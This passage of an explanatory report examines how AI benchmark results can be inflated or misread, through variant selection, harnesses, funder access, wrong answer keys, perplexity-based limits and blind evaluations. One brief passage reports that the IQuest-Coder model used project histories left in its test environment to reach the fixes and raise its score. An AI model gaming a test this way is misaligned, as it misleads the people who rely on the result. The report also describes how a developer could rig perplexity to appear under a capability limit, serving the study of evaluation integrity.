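LMArena denied having a secret policy. Its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought this missed the main point (*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). He wanted each top score to come with the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it dropped. Milgrom's sceptical buyer needs the same information to discount a seller's best results.

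The site has since made some of the changes its critics wanted. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It also promised a public list of retired models. Under the rules Arena (2026) updated in April, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes.

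New votes reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck, much as a second test used only for the winner would, but they may do so slowly. If the site pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias only to about seven points.

Companies can still test several variants, and the rules do not require anyone to publish how many were tested or what the unlisted ones scored. The platform promised in its 2025 rules to release every vote behind the leaderboard, but the 2026 rules mention only "a fraction" of its data.

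Arena publishes some of its own errors. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one new source of votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases before counting these votes.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model scored 1,417 on the Arena. That score put Maverick in second place, but the version people could download was different.

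The operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version's answers tended to be long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. It dropped to fifth when the site adjusted its ratings for length and formatting. The standard version came 32nd when the operators tested it. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please voters.

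Second place and 32nd place are both poor summaries of how capable the model was. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close, and that some older models ranked above popular ones from Anthropic. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that the group was tracking when it was released.

Some people suspected Meta of training the model on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it and blamed uneven performance on other firms' early attempts to run the model. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

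*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this remark as an admission of manipulation. That seems fair, since LeCun was a senior insider and the remark fits what happened on the Arena. But he was also leaving to start a company and was openly critical of Meta's management, and the remark doesn't support the more serious accusation of training on test questions. The Arena score was a real result, and Meta's announcement labeled the tested model experimental. The score was misleading because readers naturally took it as a guide to the model they could download.

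### What 101,955 published results contain

Unusually, outsiders produce all of the Arena's scores. To study the wider record of published results, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. They then checked who had reported each result and whether others would have enough information to repeat the test.

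For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Most of these scores seem to come from third parties, not the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test MMLU, 95.5% of the 401 models had only third-party results, and 1.5% had only the developer's. Developers were most often the sole source on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, but the share was still only 15.1%. On safety benchmarks it was 0.8%.

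The 98.2% figure therefore shows how rarely a second party runs the same test. This matters even when the first tester is an outsider, because an outsider's mistake is just as hard to notice without a second test.

The reports also often omit details of how the tests were run. Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agentic tests, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of these. For the 180 pairs reported by both a developer and a third party, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings and the third parties' entries contained 16.6%.

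A score can be correct even if nobody recorded the settings, such as temperature, used to produce it. The zero also covers only what the database recorded, and a developer may have published the settings elsewhere. But missing settings make a disagreement harder to resolve. An outsider who repeats a test and gets 70% instead of 80% can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or used different settings.

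Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported scores that could be compared, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Two outsiders can also disagree, so this doesn't mean that developers inflated half of their results. For OpenAI's GPT-5 on a mathematics test called MATH-500, published scores ranged from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis.

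Some of the disagreements may not be real. Two organisations reported MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for a model listed as Llama 3.2, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the organisations may have tested different ones. A manual check found that the software that matched names across sources identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance.

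### When developers and outsiders get different scores

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with the results of its own runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

One exception was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported that it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, give or take three points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single run would typically be off by about three and a half points, and chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature. The gaps that Reuel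 and colleagues found make discrepancies like this hard to explain.

Outside evaluators' scores sometimes need correcting too. Artificial Analysis at first gave Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, 36 points on its index. Scout's score rose to 43 after Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and many models' scores jumped although the models had not changed, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Anyone who had compared developers' figures with Epoch AI's old ones would have mistaken the effect of its weaker set-up for inflation by the developers.

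Developers' figures can also have technical problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI managed to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems when it tested two models. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the missing 23. A more serious problem affected IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on the same benchmark. A developer outside the company noticed that the test environment appeared to contain each software project's later history, including the fixes, and that the model had used it. This inflated the model's score, whether intentionally or not.

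A test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 asks models to work out how to play unfamiliar games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares results from the benchmark's standard harness with results from an adapter made by OpenAI:

| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Not stated | 7.8% |
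| Astra | Standard | Maximum | 62.7% |
| Astra | OpenAI's adapter | None | 96.7% |
| Astra | OpenAI's adapter | High | 99.9% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92.1 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra led by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points came from the switch to OpenAI's adapter and a small change in reasoning effort. This split is approximate because Sol might also have scored much higher with the adapter.

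All four scores can be accurate, and the 99.9% is useful to a customer who will run Astra with that adapter. But it is misleading as a measure of Astra's lead over a model that didn't have the same help. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both the company's preferred set-up and a standard one and report both numbers. For Astra, this would have shown how much of the lead came from the model and how much from the harness.

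Repeating a public test can't reveal whether a model memorised the answers during training, because the model will get the same inflated score no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI's GPQA comparison is therefore good evidence that developers usually report their GPQA scores honestly, but weaker evidence that the scores reflect ability on new questions. GPQA is also a multiple-choice test, so the harness affects its scores less than it affects scores on agentic tasks.

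CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced its published score on the hardest part of GPQA. But the model did better on the tests in DeepSeek's published results than on CAISI's own set. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or tuned the model to them. However, CAISI ran its agentic tests with a general-purpose harness and a limit on how much text the model could process, so some of the difference may come from the harness.

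New questions are a better check for memorised answers. Z.ai, another Chinese company, described its GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai probably ranked its model correctly among open models but overestimated how close it was to the leading American ones.

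CAISI has a stake in that last comparison, because it is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Its software test may also happen to suit Claude, much as Amazon's in-house tasks may have suited Ergo.

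## Benchmarks that AI developers design, fund or choose

A developer can influence a benchmark score before anyone runs the test by paying for the questions, writing them or choosing which ability to measure. If an outsider repeats the test, the new score will be subject to the same influence. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

### FrontierMath and the score for o3

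In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a private collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems that was not yet finished.

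The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. It then disclosed the funding, but not OpenAI's ownership or access, which became public later. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems knew none of this. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint on the forum LessWrong, most of them had the impression that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

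OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Both figures are long outdated as a guide to what AI can do, but the gap between them is still evidence about self-reported scores.

Epoch AI suggested innocent reasons why OpenAI's score for o3 was higher than its own. OpenAI might have used a better harness or allowed more computing power per answer, and it had tested o3 on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI staff added that the company had tuned the model for speed and everyday use between showing it in December and releasing it. OpenAI's December chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, but the announcement emphasised the higher one.

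OpenAI's access to the solutions also raises the suspicion that it used them to develop o3. The company said it had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. The project's lead at Epoch AI believed the reported score was accurate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the unfinished set of 50 problems. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation".

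That conclusion seems too strong. The deal weakens the evidence for OpenAI's own scores, but it gives no reason to doubt Epoch AI's results for a Google or Anthropic model. Memorised answers also poorly explain the gap, because a model trained on the solutions would probably have done well when Epoch AI tested it too. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, by trying several harnesses and keeping the one that scores best. This inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of several variants.

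The set of 50 problems can expose only gross cheating. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen, and 15% of the 50 whose solutions the developer hasn't seen. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results, and that Epoch AI had disclosed the funding only to contributors who asked. For future benchmarks, it promised to keep ownership, offer every AI company access on equal terms and name the funders before release. However, OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned, and at the time it was also the only AI company with access to Tier 4, a harder set that was about to be released.

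Others have tried to avoid the problem. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test made from their own unpublished research, took no commercial funding, according to UNU's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems* (2026). Google DeepMind has tried a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing in cryptographically secure environments. In principle, such an environment lets an evaluator run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing what the other wants to protect.

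### Tests that ranked a competitor first

In November 2026, a Google team released a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took first place. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants, meant to test whether a model that can do a task will do it every time.

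The team collected six answers to each prompt. If *c* of the six are correct, the prompt's score is the chance that four answers drawn from the six at random are all correct:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4).

This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' scores, so a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right scores only 33% for that family. Small differences in accuracy therefore become large differences in the final score:

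| Model | Developer | Single answers correct | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Google made several choices that could have favoured its own models. It used a Gemini model to grade the answers. It also counted refusals as failures, and only Anthropic's models refused. But Kelly and colleagues measured the effect of these choices. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers that Gemini had marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct, though this check could not detect wrong answers that Gemini had marked correct. Counting every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct would have swapped only three pairs of neighbouring models in a ranking of 18.

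The selection of prompts may even have hurt Google. A prompt qualified only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. The panel for the original prompts had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. For the variants, the team added one more model each from Google and Anthropic.

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticise a stricter version of this method used in Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. They say the organisers kept only questions that five chosen models all failed. In their extreme example, two models can each do half of all tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first can do and the second can't, so the first scores 100% and the second scores zero.

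Humanity's First Exam is much less distorted than that, because a single failure by one model was enough to include a question, and none of the seven panel models appears in the main ranking. But new models may share some weaknesses with older ones from the same company. If so, the exam targets more weaknesses of Google's and Anthropic's models than of OpenAI's, and part of Astra's lead comes from which models were on the panel. Google's team seems to have put its own company's models at a disadvantage, presumably unintentionally.

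In September 2025, OpenAI launched GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert in just under half of the comparisons, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so in about 40%. OpenAI attributed part of Claude's lead to attractive formatting and reported that GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. That may well be correct, but companies have less reason to look for such explanations when their own model wins.

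These two cases show that a company's own benchmark doesn't always put its own model first. They are much weaker evidence of how often companies hide bad results. Suppose three companies have equally good models and one of them builds 12 benchmarks. On average, its model will lead on four and trail on eight. If the company publishes all four good results and only two bad ones, a third of its published benchmarks will show a competitor ahead. An observer would probably find that record impressively honest, even though the company hid six of its eight bad results.

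A company can also gain from publishing a test that it loses. Google's best model beat Anthropic's best by 12 points on Humanity's First Exam, and Google can later announce an improvement on any weakness the test reveals. OpenAI announced such an improvement on GDPval when it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, advertising that the model matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons.

### Private tests from companies that sell training data

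Google kept 432 of the exam's 544 prompts private because public test questions tend to end up on the internet, where developers collect training data. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 worked out 57% of the masked answers to MMLU, a public test of general knowledge. A private test largely solves this problem, but users must then trust whoever keeps the questions. Wohnig and colleagues warn that the keeper alone controls who gets tested, which questions count and how to score them.

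Some companies that run benchmarks, such as Scale AI, also sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. Such a company could choose questions that favour an important customer, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

The ranking could favour customers even if everyone acts in good faith. A data company employs people to write example answers for training and to judge answers in tests. If the same people do both, they will tend to prefer models trained on their own writing. Researchers simulated this using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the new models' answers to 805 other questions. Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that same model 49.3% of the time.

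The choice of judge turned a near tie into a clear win, even though neither new model had seen the test questions. The effect could be smaller in real companies, because a changing staff of human experts may have less uniform preferences than a single AI model. Using different people for training and testing would reduce the effect further.

Having both public and private versions of a test makes memorisation easier to detect. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, says the exam also has a private set of questions of the same quality and difficulty as the public ones. A model that does much better on the public set has probably seen some of it in training. This check still depends on the company that holds the private questions.

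Wohnig and colleagues propose that, before a test, the people running it publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. They would later release a random part of the test so that others could check it against the fingerprint. This would stop an organiser from changing questions after seeing the scores, but not from choosing questions beforehand that suit a customer. To reduce that risk, Wohnig and colleagues propose having many independent contributors write and review the questions on a platform called PeerBench. They built a prototype of the platform, so they too have an interest in people distrusting the existing tests.

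### Wrong answer keys

Secrecy also means fewer people can notice mistakes in the official answers. Even public tests have contained such mistakes for years. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU by Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the official key.

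Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the answer key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was correct in 61. In one of those 61 questions, a country imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both net exports and GDP fall, while the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. An earlier expert review had corrected 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29 were newly found.

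Looking for unanimous disagreement misses many errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys in the study's questions, and all 12 models gave answers that differed from the key for only 34 of them, or 40%. If the method finds the same share of uncorrected errors, about 160 of the 5,406 keys, or 3%, are wrong. That error rate matters little for a model that scores 60%, but it may be larger than the gap between two leading models.

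Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the scores of models that answer correctly and raise the scores of models that have memorised the key. These errors are useful for detecting memorisation, because a model that repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers has either made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key or been exposed to it.

A low score may mean that the answer key is wrong, and developers will be quick to suspect this when the score is their own. They have less reason to recheck answers marked correct. A review limited to the apparent failures can raise a score but never lower it. Yue and Vance's method avoids favouring any one company because it treats a key as suspect only when models from three competitors all reject it. In other cases, reviewers could check a random sample of answers marked right along with those marked wrong, without knowing which model gave them.

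### A measure for limiting AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by a measure called perplexity. He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, called for agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

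Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 80% and 20% to the two tokens that actually came next. The product of these probabilities is 0.16, its square root is 0.4, and the perplexity is 1/0.4 = 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a lower number means a better model. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss.

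Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, using natural logarithms), according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed, held-out set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then.

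Those figures are a first-party evaluation, since OpenAI trained the models, supplied the text, proposed the measure and took the measurements. Publishing the figures gave competitors useful information, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's only motive was publicity.

Developers' incentives would change if a limit depended on perplexity. As with tests of dangerous abilities, a developer would want its model to look weak, so it would want to report a higher perplexity. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one drawback is that a developer could easily make the figure look worse without making the model less capable.

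*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests how a developer could make a model appear to comply with a perplexity limit. Suppose that log-perplexity may not fall below 0.70 and that a new model would reach 0.60. Its developer trains it to give every token containing the letter Z a probability a million times too small. Each such token then adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the total. If one token in 100 contains a Z, the average rises by 0.14 to 0.74, and the model appears to comply. Yet a model that never uses the letter could surely still be extremely capable, including at writing software and proving theorems.

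An inspector would catch a trick this crude, but a developer could spread the damage over thousands of rare tokens. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a larger set of rules.

Companies could also get different perplexity scores without cheating. Suppose two models both give a certain word a 25% chance of coming next. If the first model treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Measuring per character instead of per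 token would fix this particular problem.

Perplexity also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's internal score for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed a similar problem in OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

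In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would hold under a real limit, because companies would put more effort into everything the limit did not cover. Kaplan still objects that this effort would go into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims.

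Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since a token-based limit would disadvantage its models and Kaplan prefers Anthropic's own score. But Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect later training. Anyone can also check the logic of the gaming objection without trusting Anthropic.

Kaplan would keep perplexity and add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers would also want low scores on these measures if a limit depended on them, so an outside body would have to run the tests, and it would need enough access and skill to bring out a model's full ability. Using all the measures together would make a doctored perplexity easier to notice, because a model that predicts text badly but does research well would look suspicious.

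## Blind tests run and graded by outsiders

A developer has the least influence over a test when outsiders choose both the questions and the graders. Speech recognition researchers adopted a similar approach in the 1980s, years after a prominent engineer accused people in the field of fooling their funders and themselves.

### Hidden recordings

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter titled *Whither Speech Recognition?* He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building machines and showing them off but seldom running an experiment that could have proved them wrong. He thought they were also fooling themselves, because glamour and deceit "blind the takers of funds as much as they blind the givers".

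When the US defence research agency DARPA returned to funding speech research in the 1980s, it had its teams work on shared tasks. Every team trained its system on the same recordings. A separate government body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, held back other recordings for the test and scored all the transcripts in the same way. The usual measure was the word error rate:

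word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken.

A system that turns "close the front door" into "clothes the door" has one wrong word and one missing word out of four, for an error rate of 50%.

DARPA could now see whether the research it funded was reducing errors, and teams soon found out if their systems worked only on their own recordings. But the teams still ran their own systems, so the organisers had to trust them not to have a person listen to the test recordings and correct the output.

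### Proteins with unpublished structures

Biologists have run a similar test every two years since 1994. It is called CASP, for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, and asks teams to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids:

1. Laboratories that have found a protein's structure by experiment, or are about to, tell the organisers before they publish it.
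2. The organisers release only the sequence.
3. Each team submits its predicted structures by a deadline, typically a few weeks later.
4. Independent assessors, who see code numbers instead of team names, compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

The main score first lines up the two structures as well as possible. It then takes the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four:

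score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

A prediction scores 89.5 if 70% of it is within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of it within 8. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4.

DeepMind did not publish AlphaFold's code until July 2021, so in 2020 nobody else could run it. Biologists believed the result anyway because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, could not have trained on their unpublished structures, and was competing with about a hundred other teams on the same sequences. The dispute over Google's AlphaChip has lasted for years largely because chip design had no comparable blind test.

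The score was so high that some organisers wondered whether the team had cheated, *Science* magazine reported at the time. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, gave the team a protein whose structure Lupas's laboratory had been trying to solve for ten years. AlphaFold's prediction let the laboratory make sense of its old X-ray data within half an hour. No one had solved the structure before, so a leaked answer could not explain this result.

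DeepMind ran AlphaFold itself, but this mattered little because no human expert could have predicted the structures that accurately and submitted them as AlphaFold's. Who runs the model matters a great deal in mathematics, where a human can supply the missing idea.

### One exam, two sets of graders

A proof also has no experimental structure to compare it with, so somebody has to read it. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each tested a model on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. The contest's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had not entered, so it recruited three former medallists to grade its model's proofs and then posted the proofs online, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Both models scored 35 out of 42, with full marks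 on the first five problems and none on the sixth.

Official grading still mattered even though the scores agreed. The lowest score that earned a gold medal was 35, so a lenient grader who excused a skipped step worth one point could have turned a silver into a gold. The matching scores also don't show how strict OpenAI's graders were, because the two panels read different proofs. To find out, the coordinators would have had to grade OpenAI's proofs. OpenAI's best defence against a charge of leniency was that it had published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes.

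The coordinators could grade the proofs Google's model wrote, but grading can't establish how the model produced them. Google and OpenAI both reported that their models had worked without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Google's statement that it gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. OpenAI, by contrast, said it had not optimised its model for the contest. Yet Alexander Wei of OpenAI told Scientific American that the team had made "a mad dash" to do well at the IMO. OpenAI's two statements may both be true, since the team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics, but they leave an outsider unsure how much the team prepared specifically for the contest.

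Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), warned about this on the weekend of the announcements. Tao imagined a human team whose students get several days per problem, work together on questions their leader has rewritten in a more convenient form, and submit only their best attempt, or quietly withdraw if none is good. Students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules might then win gold. Tao therefore cautioned against comparing results when contestants had chosen their own methods, and declined to comment on self-reported results unless the method had been public before the contest.

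Official grading doesn't solve this problem unless entrants also commit in advance to a method and to being named. Otherwise, a company whose model scored 20 can keep the result private, and few people will know that it tried.

A company that waits for outside grading can also lose publicity. OpenAI announced its score on July 19. Google waited for the IMO to certify its result and announced it two days later, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

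### First Proof's trial run

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them did not guarantee success in research. Eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test whether AI could succeed in research too. On February 5, 2026, they published ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove bigger ones) from their own unpublished work. Anyone could try to prove them, and the team would reveal its own proofs nine days later.

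The problems were not as new as the team had hoped. A nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and an archived copy of one team member's website contained a proof sketch for the first, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran its own unreleased model on questions that outsiders had chosen. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. The company acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them.

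Picking the best of several attempts can raise the success rate considerably. If a model has a 30% chance of proving a lemma on each independent try, and a mathematician can recognise a correct proof, three tries raise the chance of success to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A mathematician working with the model could get that benefit too, but the 66% measures the two together, not the model alone.

OpenAI's verdict on its proofs was fairly accurate, partly because outsiders helped. Pachocki, its chief scientist, first said that six of the ten had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, the company withdrew its claim about problem 2 and stood by the other five. Five correct out of six is reasonable for "a high chance", and far more accurate than the NeurIPS authors' forecasts. But experts had given feedback on the proofs, and OpenAI changed its mind about problem 2 after reading First Proof's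 commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Google's Aletheia system seemed to prove six of the lemmas, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies at least partly solved up to eight, while everyone using public models managed three. The companies may have had better models, better harnesses or more help from people. Google said that no human had intervened, but outsiders could not check this.

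### The second batch

For the next round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the models and hired the graders. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Mathematicians from different fields contributed ten problems they had already solved, with unpublished solutions of at most eight pages. They recorded in advance how new and difficult they thought their solutions were, and agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. The organisers also had them try the problems on several public models, through a service that kept no data, and dropped two candidate problems that turned out to follow quickly from existing papers.

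Four systems each got one attempt at the ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help, on cloud computers that the organisers controlled. The developers wrote the harness or prompt beforehand. This arrangement lets developers use their skill at elicitation but prevents them from retrying a problem or choosing among the answers.

The organisers then gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and sent each one to two or three of 30 expert referees. The referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or deserving rejection, and the first two grades counted as a pass. A mathematical gap was minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without a second review. A correct proof passed no matter how badly it was written.

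The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because one system crashed on one problem. The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions, and three in need of major revisions, and they rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

| System | Developer | Problems passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
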